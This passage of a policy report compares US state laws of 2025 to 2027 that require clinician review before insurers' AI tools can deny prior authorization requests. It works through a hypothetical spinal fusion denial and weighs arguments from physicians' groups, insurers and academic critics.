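| Arizona HB 2175 | Passed 2025 | Medical director | Yes, for advice from any source | – | – | – | Health plans |
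| Maryland HB 820 and HB 1563 | Passed 2025; 1 June 2026 | AI may not replace a provider's judgment | – | Yes | To the state | Quarterly reports; state audit | Health plans, drug benefit managers, review agents |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed 2025 | – | Yes | – | To providers, enrollees and the public | – | Health plans |
| Texas SB 815 | Plans from 1 Jan 2026 | Left to existing law | Stricter: software may not decide even partly | – | – | State audit at any time | Plans under the state's utilization review law |
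| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Licensed physician or health professional | Yes | Yes | To the state | Yearly share of AI-aided denials; state audit | State-regulated and public employee plans |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026; reviewer rules 1 Jan 2027 | Physician in a similar specialty, or clinical peer | Yes | – | – | – | State-regulated and public employee plans |
| Indiana HB 1271 (mainly downcoding) | 1 July 2026 | A person must review the record before downcoding | Yes, for downcoding | Medical record | Yes, for denials and downcoding | – | Insurers; providers for their own claims |
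| Minnesota HF 4188 | 25 Aug 2026 or 1 Jan 2027 | Physician | Yes, possibly stricter | – | To enrollees and the state | – | Utilization review organizations |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 Oct 2026 | Licensed physician or other health professional | Yes | Yes | To policyholders | Annual certification | Health insurers |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 Jan 2027 | Qualified professional must review | Yes | Yes | To the state | Accuracy audits; reports | Insurers, benefit managers, review organizations, managed care |
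| Georgia SB 444 | 1 Jan 2027 | A person reviews; a clinical peer takes part | No | – | – | – | Companies under Chapter 46 |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 Jan 2027 | Reviewer with independent medical judgment | Yes, for advice from any source | – | To the state and on a website | Public approval and denial figures | Health insurers |
| Illinois SB 3114 (downcoding) | 1 Jan 2028 | A person must make or review each downcoding | Yes, for downcoding | Submitted billing information | – | – | Payers, except self-insured ERISA plans and workers' compensation |

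### One denied request in Texas, Washington and Iowa

Suppose the surgeon's request for a spinal fusion includes a faxed record of physical therapy, but the insurer's software fails to read it, reports that the patient has not tried therapy, and recommends denial. An internist on the insurer's staff reads the software's summary and agrees without opening the file. The surgeon receives a denial the same day.

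In **Texas**, the result depends on the meaning of "partly." The software supplied the only reason for the denial, so the patient can argue that it made at least part of the decision. The insurer would answer that the internist made the decision and the software only gave advice, which the legislature chose not to ban. The denial letter must include the reason, so the surgeon can spot the mistake and resend the therapy record, but the letter need not disclose that software made the mistake.

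**Washington.** The patient has a clearer case because Washington law required the internist to review and consider the surgeon's recommendation and the patient's history. Reading a summary that omits the therapy probably falls short of that duty, regardless of how large a role the software played. An internist may make the decision if it falls within their scope of practice. The letter must list the internist's credentials, which would show the surgeon that no spine specialist oversaw the decision. The insurer would also have to decide whether to count this denial as "aided" by AI in its yearly report.

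**Iowa.** The outcome depends on the date of the request. If it is made in December 2026, the only protection HF 2635 offers is the sole-basis rule. The insurer can argue that the internist's agreement was a second basis, and the patient can reply that unsupported agreement doesn't count as one. If the request is made in January 2027, the denial would be unlawful because an internist does not practice in the same or a similar specialty as a spine surgeon. The insurer would need a suitable Iowa-licensed specialist to make the decision and sign the reasons. Even then, the act expressly requires a review of the medical records only on appeal.

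The order of strictness changes if the software keeps a request waiting for more documents and the insurer never denies it. Washington and Iowa both restrict the use of AI alone to delay care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas, the strictest of the three on denials, has no rule about delay in SB 815. If the insurer offers injections instead of surgery, Iowa treats that as a downgrade and applies the same reviewer rules as for a denial. Washington bars insurers from using AI alone to make this change and lets the patient appeal, but its rule that only a licensed professional may decide mentions only denials.

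### Why the counts differ

Published counts vary because they have different cutoff dates and include different kinds of law. KFF counted nine states in late April 2026, before Georgia, Iowa and Minnesota completed their laws in May. RISE and Becker's list seven laws for 2026, including Illinois's downcoding law but not Indiana's, which RISE mentions separately along with Maryland's reporting law.

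Manatt Health counts six laws in six states for 2026 and puts the two downcoding laws in a separate group. It names five of the six states (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota and Utah), so its count must omit Iowa or Washington, though both passed laws on AI in prior authorization.

RISE counts "more than a dozen" states across all years by adding California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland to its seven. It names no statute for Connecticut. Replacing Connecticut with Minnesota and Indiana gives 14 states, or 13 without Indiana, whose limits on automated decisions concern downcoding.

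Some lists also include guidance from insurance regulators. By August 2025, 24 states had adopted a bulletin in which the NAIC reminds insurers that existing law applies to their AI and sets out how it expects them to govern it. The American Medical Association points out that such bulletins are not enforceable as law. Including them would more than double the number of states listed.

### Bills that failed, and Connecticut's rules

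Most proposals do not pass. Manatt Health counted 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, and six enacted laws. Some of the failed bills proposed stricter rules than the enacted laws contain.

Louisiana's SB 246 would have required a licensed physician to review all the medical records and sign every adverse determination. If a patient appealed because the insurer had used AI, the insurer could not have used AI again in any later review of the claim. No law in the table appears to contain this restriction on later reviews. The Senate withdrew the bill on 28 May. New Hampshire's HB 1406, which also died, would have made insurers record whether AI had assisted with a claim, giving regulators records to examine. Florida's HB 527, which died in committee in March, would have barred insurers from basing decisions to pay or deny claims solely on AI.

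Pennsylvania's HB 1925 would require a provider to review the patient's records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI before a denial. A written assessment would make it harder for a reviewer to agree with the AI within seconds and leave no record. Insurers would also have to disclose their use of AI to providers and members and file a compliance statement every year. A nearly identical Senate bill, SB 1113, would let the state suspend new enrollment at insurers that broke the rules. The National Law Review reported on 2 July that lawmakers had tabled HB 1925 in May. Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on 30 November, and any bill that had not passed by then must be reintroduced.

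Oklahoma's HB 3675 would have required a "qualified human professional" to review AI decisions, without requiring that person to exercise independent judgment. The National Law Review still called the bill pending in July, but Oklahoma is not on Manatt Health's list of the seven legislatures still in session that summer, so the bill had probably already failed. Rhode Island passed AI laws in June, but the ones Manatt Health describes concern chatbots, therapists and the recording of patient visits, not insurers' decisions.

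Connecticut has acted without a statute. On 16 September 2026, the state announced rules on AI for its employees' health plans, as Golvala (2026) reported in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*. These rules do not currently cover ordinary private insurance, but the state's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, would like lawmakers to extend such rules to every health plan the state regulates.

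## The case for requiring a clinician behind every denial

Supporters of these laws want software to speed up approvals and a qualified clinician behind every denial. In 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA) argued for limits on AI in claims decisions before a national council of state insurance legislators, where insurers' representatives called a model law premature. The Washington State Medical Association developed SB 5395 with the state's hospital association and a surgical practice (WSMA, 2026). Patient advocates also backed the effort. Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1566* (2025) lists Northwest Health Law Advocates and the state's National Organization for Women among the supporters of an earlier companion bill. Doctors and hospitals earn money from care that insurers approve, so they have a financial as well as a professional interest in these laws.

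Senator Tina Orwall, the Democratic sponsor of Washington's law, said AI could help insurers process a large volume of requests, but only physicians should be able to deny care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee*, 2026). Kay Kirkpatrick, the Republican sponsor of Georgia's SB 444, gave a similar reason after the governor signed it: "These are life or death things" (WGAU Radio, *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions*).

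Their argument, put together from these and other statements, runs as follows:

1. Whether care is medically necessary depends on the individual patient.
2. Software that learned from groups of patients can miss what is unusual about one of them.
3. A wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval, and few patients appeal.
4. A doctor can question a licensed reviewer, and a licensing board can discipline one, but nobody can do either to software.
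5. Software may therefore approve care alone, but it may not deny care alone.

### The individual patient

Bindu Nayak, an endocrinologist and vice president of the Washington State Medical Association, wants decisions to rest on "individualized clinical judgment." Her position nearly follows from the definition of medical necessity, which depends on the patient's own condition. Suppose a plan covers spinal fusion only after six weeks of physical therapy, but a patient's heart condition makes the therapy unsafe. A clinician who reads the file can see why the requirement doesn't suit that patient.

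But the clinician can help only if the plan allows exceptions to its criteria. Like the software, the reviewer works from a file. Ettore Palazzo, who runs the Washington hospital system EvergreenHealth, said the bill would leave decisions to "qualified clinicians who know the patient," but that describes the treating surgeon better than the insurer's doctor. The sponsors and medical societies offer no figure for how often an unusual detail should change the result.

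### What software can miss

The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* argues more specifically that insurers' tools often rely on data that lag behind medical science and current guidelines. Stanford researchers have also warned that an algorithm trained on past coverage decisions can preserve their flaws, according to *65% Of Michiganders Don't Want AI Used To Deny Insurance Claims* (2026), from the Michigan news service MIRS. If reviewers used to refuse fusion to patients who had skipped therapy for good reasons, a model trained on their decisions would learn to predict refusals in such cases.

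These are claims of fact that an insurer or regulator could test for each tool. The argument is stronger against tools that cannot use the relevant details of a patient's case. A predictive model with no field for heart conditions cannot take one into account, whereas a language model that reads the whole record might. Learning from groups is not a fault in itself, since doctors also rely on trials that report how groups of patients fared.

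Even an accurate tool may not give reasons that a patient can check. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* quotes Alex Bores, a computer scientist and Democratic member of the New York Assembly, who objected to adding "a layer that cannot by its nature explain itself" to decisions that people already find baffling. His objection applies less to fixed rules, which an insurer can print in full. Language models can write out reasons, but these may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

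### The harm from a wrong denial

*How health insurance coverage denials affect Americans*, a survey by the health research foundation Commonwealth Fund, gives some idea of the harm from denials. Among privately insured working-age adults, 21 percent said that in the past year an insurer had denied care a doctor recommended for them or a relative. Of those who had a prior authorization denial, 41 percent said it delayed care and 28 percent said a health problem got worse. These are patients' own accounts, and they include denials that were correct under the plan's criteria.

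A wrong denial is likely to stand because doctors often don't appeal. Only 20 percent of physicians in an AMA survey said they always do (Lubell, 2025, *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*). As reasons for not appealing, 67 percent cited doubts, based on past experience, that an appeal would succeed, 55 percent cited a lack of resources, and over half said the patient could not wait.

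Wrong approvals also do harm. They raise costs for everyone who pays premiums, and an unnecessary spinal fusion exposes the patient to the risks of surgery. The operation can't be fully reversed, while a denial can be overturned on appeal. Whether wrong denials are worse on the whole therefore depends on how one weighs one patient's untreated illness against smaller costs to many people.

Even if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval, that doesn't by itself require a human reviewer. Suppose it does ten times as much harm. If there is a 20 percent chance that a patient needs the care, the expected harm is 2 units for denial (0.2 × 10) and 0.8 for approval (0.8 × 1). Denial is less harmful only when the chance is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. An insurer could program software to follow that rule. Supporters of human review therefore need a reason to distrust the software's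 estimate in unusual cases, or a reason to want a person to decide even when the estimate is good.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The second reason is accountability. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said "AI should never function as an unaccountable black box," and he wants insurers to reveal whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision. A reviewing physician has a license that can be revoked, and a treating surgeon can ask that physician why the therapy requirement still applied.

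Licensing boards can discipline clinicians. Whether that threat makes insurers' reviewers more careful is a factual question, and neither Orwall nor Whyte cites a case in which a board punished a doctor over a denial. Regulators can also fine an insurer for what its software does, so the company would still be responsible for a denial by software. At its core, the supporters' position is a judgment about fairness. They think a person with professional duties to patients should decide before an insurer refuses care, and they could hold that view even if software made fewer mistakes than doctors.

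This works only if the patient or surgeon can find the reviewer. The original version of Washington's HB 1566 would have required insurers to put an identifier for the decision-maker and the supervising physician's national provider number on each notice, and to offer the requesting provider a conversation with a peer after a denial. A House committee replaced these provisions with the credentials requirement that SB 5395 now contains, so an insurer can tell a patient that an internist oversaw the decision without identifying the internist.

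### Why software may say yes

When an insurer approves a request, patients get what they and their doctors asked for, so they have no reason to contest the decision or question a reviewer. Approvals also come sooner if no one has to read the file. An earlier AMA policy supported automation that speeds up prior authorization but called for a human to examine the patient's records before any denial.

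Citizen Portal's *Senator Kirkpatrick introduces AI guardrails for prior authorization* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Georgia committee hearing, reports that one member asked whether human review would slow down requests that were likely to succeed. Kirkpatrick reportedly answered that AI could process approvals, and that a human would review proposed denials so that someone looked at the whole medical record. If the summary is accurate, she expected more than SB 444 provides, because the act does not require the peer to open the record.

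The sponsor of Alabama's SB 63 may have intended the same division, even though the enacted law requires a professional to make "determinations" of every kind. The synopsis of the introduced bill, Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), reserved only decisions to "deny or reduce coverage" for a professional. That supports reading the law as allowing software to approve coverage, though lawmakers amended the bill before passing it.

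The AMA has since taken a broader position. Physicians Practice (2026) reported that AMA delegates adopted a policy in June 2026 opposing "autonomous or semiautonomous" AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage determinations. Read literally, the policy covers approvals as well as denials. It also calls for audits of these tools every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly.

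### What the AMA surveys measure

The statistic supporters quote most often comes from a survey the AMA released in February 2025. Of the 1,000 practicing physicians surveyed, 400 in primary care and 600 in other specialties, 61 percent were concerned that AI was leading to more denials, according to Medical Economics' *Physicians warn that AI will undermine judgment, increase prior authorization denials* (2025).

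This figure measures concern, and coverage has overstated it. The headline of Lubell's article for the AMA presents the rise in denials as fact, and the line below it states that over 60 percent of doctors say AI tools "systematically deny" necessary care. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution cited the figure in March 2026 as if the survey were new that month. Physicians usually cannot see whether software contributed to a denial, so their answers can't establish how many denials it caused.

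The AMA surveyed another 1,000 physicians in December 2025 and released the results on 13 May 2026, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (2026). Six in ten were concerned that AI might further increase denials, about the same share as in the earlier survey. The AMA also reports that 74 percent thought denials had risen over the past five years, compared with 75 percent before. Of the physicians surveyed, 26 percent said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, such as hospitalization or death. This includes harm from delays as well as denials.

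### Human reviewers make mistakes too

Opponents of HB 1566 told the Washington committee that when there is a denial, "it is done by a human." If so, people made many of the denials that supporters complain about. In one of the supporters' main examples, licensed doctors at Cigna also made the denials, reportedly rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

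Supporters reply that the reviewer must be qualified and actually review the case. Kirkpatrick said Georgia had worked for years on defining who may decide, and that the decision-maker should be "someone who knows something about what you're talking about." Under the earlier AMA policy, reviewers should also have expertise in the service and no incentive to deny it. Some witnesses in Washington went further and said clinicians who conduct peer reviews should have no affiliation with the insurer.

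The AMA's newer survey suggests that doctors see few such reviewers. Henry reports in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers' prior authorization promises* that insurers had pledged to have a medical professional review every request they did not approve, starting in June 2025. Only 24 percent of physicians agreed that a licensed and qualified physician was reviewing denials based on medical necessity. Of those who had peer-to-peer calls, 16 percent said the insurer's representative often or always had the right qualifications. These are opinions from one side of a dispute, and doctors whose requests were denied may judge the insurer's reviewers harshly.

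Making this reply also means conceding that a human reviewer is not enough. The reply is a better argument for Iowa's and Georgia's specialty requirements than for Washington's law, which accepts any licensed health professional acting within their scope of practice. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says that most of these laws do not specify how much review is enough.

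### Public opinion

Prior authorization is unpopular even when AI isn't mentioned. SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults in January 2026. People with insurance named prior authorization as their biggest problem with health care apart from cost, and 32 percent called it a major burden.

The public is also wary of letting AI make important decisions alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients get priority for a medical procedure. About half would keep AI out of such decisions entirely. The participants came from online panels rather than a random sample, and deciding which patients get priority for a procedure is different from deciding whether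 insurance covers it.

In the Michigan poll that MIRS reported, 65 percent of 641 registered voters strongly supported a ban on insurers using AI to deny claims, including 69 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. Progress Michigan, a progressive group that favors human control of these decisions, commissioned the poll. Such a ban would be stricter than most of the state laws, which let AI recommend a denial.

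People may not share the supporters' view that software can safely approve claims. YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance* reports that only 30 percent of 1,181 insured adults trusted AI to evaluate and approve claims. The question combined evaluation and approval, so some respondents may have been thinking of denials.

### Support from both parties

Georgia's legislature passed SB 444 with no votes against it. Alabama's SB 63, whose only sponsor was a Republican, passed the Senate 27 to 0 and the House 102 to 0, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 33 to 0, according to LegiScan's *AL SB63* (2026). Democrats led Washington's SB 5395 with Republican co-sponsors, and one senator at first voted against it. The House then passed an amended version 94 to 0, and the Senate approved it 49 to 0, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington SB 5395* (2026).

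Republican physicians helped. Charles Schwertner, who wrote Texas's SB 815 with the backing of the Texas Medical Association, is a doctor like Kirkpatrick, according to Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The laws also require relatively little of insurers whose clinicians already make their denials, which probably made agreement easier.

The remaining disagreements do not follow party lines. KFF Health News places Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Maryland's Democratic leaders on the side of tighter rules, and President Trump and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, on the other side. Newsom's position is more mixed, since he signed California's SB 1120 but vetoed a broader bill that would have required disclosure of AI use on request. In Rhode Island, a bill by Democratic state senator Linda Ujifusa to restrict AI in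 coverage denials passed one chamber in 2025 but failed in the other. Ujifusa said insurers had opposed it.

Most Democrats and most Republicans want strict regulation of AI, even as Democrats have come to trust it less and Republicans more. Rutgers found that the share of Democrats who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 percent in late 2024 to 44 percent in August 2026, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 45 to 56 percent. Strict regulation still had the support of 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans.

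## The insurers' case

Insurers' associations accept the central rule of most of these laws. AHIP, in *HF 2500* (2026), a letter opposing a Minnesota bill, agreed that AI should not be the sole means of deciding whether requested care is medically necessary. The associations object to what states add to that rule, such as broad definitions of AI and requirements for audits, reports and public disclosure. They also complain that lawmakers restrict insurers' software while hospitals use AI to raise their bills.

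### Clinicians already make medical denials

In 2025 Maine considered one bill to prohibit AI in claim denials and another to require human oversight. AHIP (2025) opposed both, writing that "only humans make final determinations resulting in denials based on clinical factors." Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a congressional committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial," according to KFF Health News. Susan Halpin, who runs Connecticut's association of health plans, said health decisions remain in the "domain of humans," as Villalonga-Vivoni (2025) reported in *CT senator wants to restrict insurance companies from using AI*.

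The Texas Association of Health Plans (TAHP, 2025) told lawmakers that Texas already required a licensed physician to review and make every denial, and that the state's insurance department knew of no plan that had broken this rule. If so, a new law would add compliance work without changing who makes the denials.

AHIP's claim covers only "clinical factors," so it could be true even if software refuses requests for other reasons, such as a lapsed policy. It could also be true if doctors approve denials in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did on average. The Texas department's statement is weak evidence, because a denial letter may not show whether software was involved. Insurers can also abandon a voluntary practice unless a law requires them to continue it.

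### Faster answers

AHIP's letters list tools that approve requests, retrieve records, search clinical notes and fill in forms for the doctor. If the surgeon's spinal fusion request lacked the physical therapy record, software could ask for it immediately. Citing a 2019 survey of its members, AHIP says that "86% of initial prior authorizations are denied due to incomplete information." That can't be literally true, since insurers deny only 12 to 18 percent of standard requests in the markets KFF studied. AHIP probably means that 86 percent of initial denials are due to incomplete information.

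TAHP's vice president gave more recent examples to a Texas House committee. Hutson (2026) reports in *AI in Health Care* that a tool from OptumRx, which manages drug benefits, cut the time for a prior authorization from 8.5 hours to under 30 seconds, and that insurers respond 25 percent faster when AI pulls records directly from the provider's system. These are the industry's own figures, and Hutson doesn't explain how the companies measured them.

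Almost all the enacted laws let software approve requests, so this argument works mainly against outright bans. AHIP described Minnesota's HF 2500 as such a ban. The argument may also apply to Texas's rule that software may not even "partly" make a denial. A cautious insurer might stop using AI to summarize difficult files in case one ends in a denial, and the patients involved would then wait longer.

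### Premiums

Jeanette Thornton, AHIP's head of policy, argues that prior authorization protects patients and restrains costs. In *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (2026), she says that insurers use it less than 10 percent of the time, while up to a quarter of American health care is wasteful or even harmful. Without it, she says, employers and consumers "would face a 5% increase in their premiums annually." She does not show how she calculated this figure. She presumably means that premiums would be 5 percent higher, or $500 on a $10,000 policy, because an extra 5 percent every year would double them in about 14 years.

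Doctors dispute that prior authorization saves money. In the AMA's December 2025 survey, 88 percent said it increases the overall use of care. They named consequences including ineffective first treatments (75 percent), extra office visits (73 percent) and hospitalizations (32 percent). Neither these opinions nor Thornton's figure measures the net effect on spending.

None of the state laws abolishes prior authorization. They require a clinician to be involved in a denial, and insurers say one already is. If that is true, the basic requirement costs them almost nothing, which weakens their argument about cost. That argument is stronger against Iowa's specialty and licensing rules, because reviewers who meet them are scarcer and probably more expensive.

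Hutson also estimates that AI could save between $6.3 billion and $15 billion in Texas. This is a projection from McKinsey's estimates and the state's total premiums, and it includes savings from many uses of AI that these laws do not limit.

### Definitions, audits and differing rules

AHIP's most specific objection to HF 2500 was that the bill treated administrative and medical refusals alike. Asking a clinician to confirm that a policy has lapsed would waste the clinician's time. Many of the enacted laws avoid this problem by covering only decisions about medical necessity. States still have a reason to include ordinary rule-based software in such laws, because insurers can also use fixed rules to deny medical care in bulk.

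AHIP wants states to adopt the definitions of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In a letter on a Vermont bill, AHIP (2026) said that consistent terms would reduce compliance costs. But shared wording would not necessarily exempt simple programs, because Georgia's definition closely resembles NIST's and probably covers them.

Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. In its Maine letter, AHIP calls comprehensive reporting "cost prohibitive" and warns that auditors have no agreed standard for judging AI. AHIP would limit audits to high-risk uses, require new reports only after significant changes to a system, and give patients no new right to sue. It prefers a single national approach.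 Neither Jones nor AHIP estimates what the differing rules cost.

AHIP's own test may support more oversight than AHIP wants. It gives "high-risk clinical decisions" as an example of a use that might justify an audit, and a recommendation to refuse a spinal fusion arguably qualifies. AHIP also says that developers, not insurers, should be liable for unknown faults in purchased tools. Insurers sometimes struggle to learn how a vendor's model works; eviCore, for example, did not answer one insurer's question. But the insurer, not the patient, chooses the vendor, which is a reason to hold the insurer responsible.

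### What insurers opposed and what they gained

AHIP opposed the Maine and Minnesota bills outright. It did not contest the human review requirement in Vermont's H.814 or Rhode Island's S 2010, but asked for changes to both bills. In Rhode Island, AHIP (2026) objected to public disclosure of proprietary details, which it said could harm intellectual property and cybersecurity.

In Texas, TAHP had planned to stay neutral on SB 815 as introduced, but it opposed the committee's version because new provisions would have interfered with insurers' checks for upcoding (billing for a costlier service than the case justifies). The final act is narrower than the committee's version, and Hutson lists the act's exception for administrative support and fraud detection as a protection for insurers. The changes suited TAHP, though that doesn't prove TAHP obtained them. Hutson now summarizes the act as a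 ban on "AI-only" denials, which is less strict than the act's wording, "wholly or partly."

SB 444 gave Georgia's insurers express permission to use AI. It is unclear who asked for that clause, or whether insurers helped draft any of the 2026 laws.

### The 2025 pledge

Insurers also argue that they are fixing prior authorization themselves. On 23 June 2025, companies covering nearly eight in ten Americans made six commitments, announced by CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The table follows the terms in *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA).

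| Commitment | Due | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified clinician reviews every medical denial | Already in effect | 24% of doctors agreed that this happens |
| Fewer prior authorizations | 1 January 2026 | Industry reports an 11% cut |
| A new insurer honors existing approvals for 90 days | 1 January 2026 | Industry says insurers comply; in-network care only |
| Clear reasons for denials and help with appeals | 1 January 2026 | Industry reports better letters; a patient advocate disagrees |
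| Real-time answers for 80% of approvals, if the request is electronic and complete | 2027 | No progress figure in the April update |
| Common electronic submissions | 1 January 2027 | Standards cover 66 services; eight insurers had not signed by July |

The presentation gives the commitment on clinicians the heading "AI Limited to Approvals", but the commitment's text does not mention AI and describes the review as existing practice. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* criticizes the pledge for largely repeating existing obligations.

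According to BCBSA's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care*, insurers have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, or 11 percent, since making the pledge. But the pledge counts actions since January 2024, so some of the reduction may have come before the pledge was made. The presentation to regulators also describes the 11 percent as an expected effect for 2026. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* reports that AHIP did not say which services insurers had dropped or how the cuts differed between companies.

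Health Exec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* points out that denials may not have fallen. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 120. If 110 of those requests are for services it always approves, and it stops requiring authorization for them, it will receive 11 percent fewer requests but still deny 120. Doctors would have less paperwork, but no patient would receive care that the insurer used to refuse.

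The 80 percent target is also narrow, because it covers only approvals of complete electronic requests. A federal official said in 2025 that more than half of requests arrived by phone or fax. If 500 of 1,000 requests are electronic, 400 of those are complete and the insurer approves 340, it meets the target by answering 272 immediately, or 27 percent of all requests. Thornton describes the goal more broadly, as immediate answers to 80 percent of all complete electronic requests, which would include denials. Hutson told Texas lawmakers in August that insurers already approve about 80 percent of sufficiently documented requests automatically. That claim closely resembles the target and may not be a measured result.

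Eight insurers did not sign the April technology standards. One of them, Medica, cited a "significant technical and operational hurdle." Another, EmblemHealth, later said it would sign, and AHIP expected others to follow. Insurers also face a federal deadline of 1 January 2027 for similar technology. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) describes a survey in which only one in ten insurers was completely ready.

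The government has not published the progress dashboards that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, suggested when he announced the pledge. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician who joined Oz at the announcement, now says the pledge has "no teeth." Similar commitments in 2018 and 2023 fell short of expectations, according to Roll Call's *Major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025). Thornton answers that the commitments sometimes exceed what federal and state rules require, particularly on response times. It's too early to judge the two 2027 commitments, and most of the evidence on the earlier ones comes from the insurers.

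### AI on the other side of the bill

Hospitals and doctors use AI to record visits, choose billing codes and contest denials. The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) describes a growing number of hospitals that use AI to manage claims. Patients can ask a chatbot to draft an appeal. If software makes requests and appeals easy to produce while a clinician must handle every denial, insurers' review costs could rise even if medical care stays the same.

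Insurers focus most on billing. Suppose the spine surgeon discusses a patient's diabetes during a visit recorded by an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from the recording. The surgeon might have left the diabetes out of a typed note, but the scribe includes it, which may justify a higher billing code. HLTH (2026) puts the increase at roughly $10 to $40 for a visit coded one level higher. Even if the higher code is accurate, the insurer pays more for the same visit.

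Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, studied Blue Cross Blue Shield hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, while in the other hospitals it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. They attribute to coding about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

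The study also compared diagnoses with treatment. At hospitals where codes for anemia after childbirth grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with that code rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is fairly good evidence of excessive coding at some hospitals, though an insurer conducted the audit and picked an extreme case.

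The evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by growth in coding, not by use of AI, and inferred the connection from timing. Hutson nevertheless calls the fast-growing group the "fastest AI-adopting hospitals." He also says that $2.3 billion in hospital bills is tied to AI, while BCBSA writes that the spending "may be tied" to it. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* makes a more direct comparison, but for only one hospital. That hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced its use of AI, compared with 0.9 percent at others in the state.

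Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared how billing changed in the two groups. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services, per week (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75). At Medicare rates, the increase is worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so some of the extra money paid for additional care. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often. Physicians chose whether to use the tool, and the study could not distinguish more accurate coding from upcoding.

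Hospitals attribute the rise in complex coding to sicker patients and better records. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. That measure depends on the codes hospitals submit, so it cannot settle the dispute. The AHA also accuses insurers of upcoding, citing a federal advisory commission's finding that the practice contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

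Insurers have begun to respond with their own automation. In October 2025, Cigna began lowering many claims for complex visits by one level unless the records clearly supported the higher one, according to *Policy brief* by Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025). They warn of an arms race that adds paperwork and does little for patients.

Most of the state laws concern refusals on grounds of medical necessity, so they would not stop an insurer from challenging an inflated code. The argument that one-sided limits raise costs therefore applies mainly to the downcoding laws in Illinois and Indiana. Indiana's law also restricts providers' use of AI. Hutson wants Texas to regulate both sides too, by requiring disclosure when AI affects a bill and letting the insurance commissioner audit hospitals' billing software.

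## The case that human review is not enough

Some critics agree that a clinician should be responsible for every denial but think the new laws don't address the harder problems. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and three colleagues worry about what an insurer's software shows the clinician. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants states to test the software before insurers use it. The consumer advocates who take part in the NAIC's work want regulators to look at how insurers manage their reviewers as well as their tools.

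These critics agree with the laws' supporters on several points. Mello and the consumer advocates would let software approve clear requests, and Mello calls outright bans on AI a "memory failure" because the process worked so badly without it. Oliva sees progress in the federal rule that requires a clinician's review in Medicare Advantage. Like the AMA, the consumer advocates want audits and properly trained reviewers.

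### How a summary can shape a review

In the spinal fusion request described earlier, the insurer's software missed the physical therapy record, and the reviewing physician receives a summary that recommends denial. In Stanford Medicine's interview *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026), Mello explains that the physician will tend to agree because the summary makes "no" the default. To reverse it, the physician has to find a reason in the file, while agreeing takes no further work.

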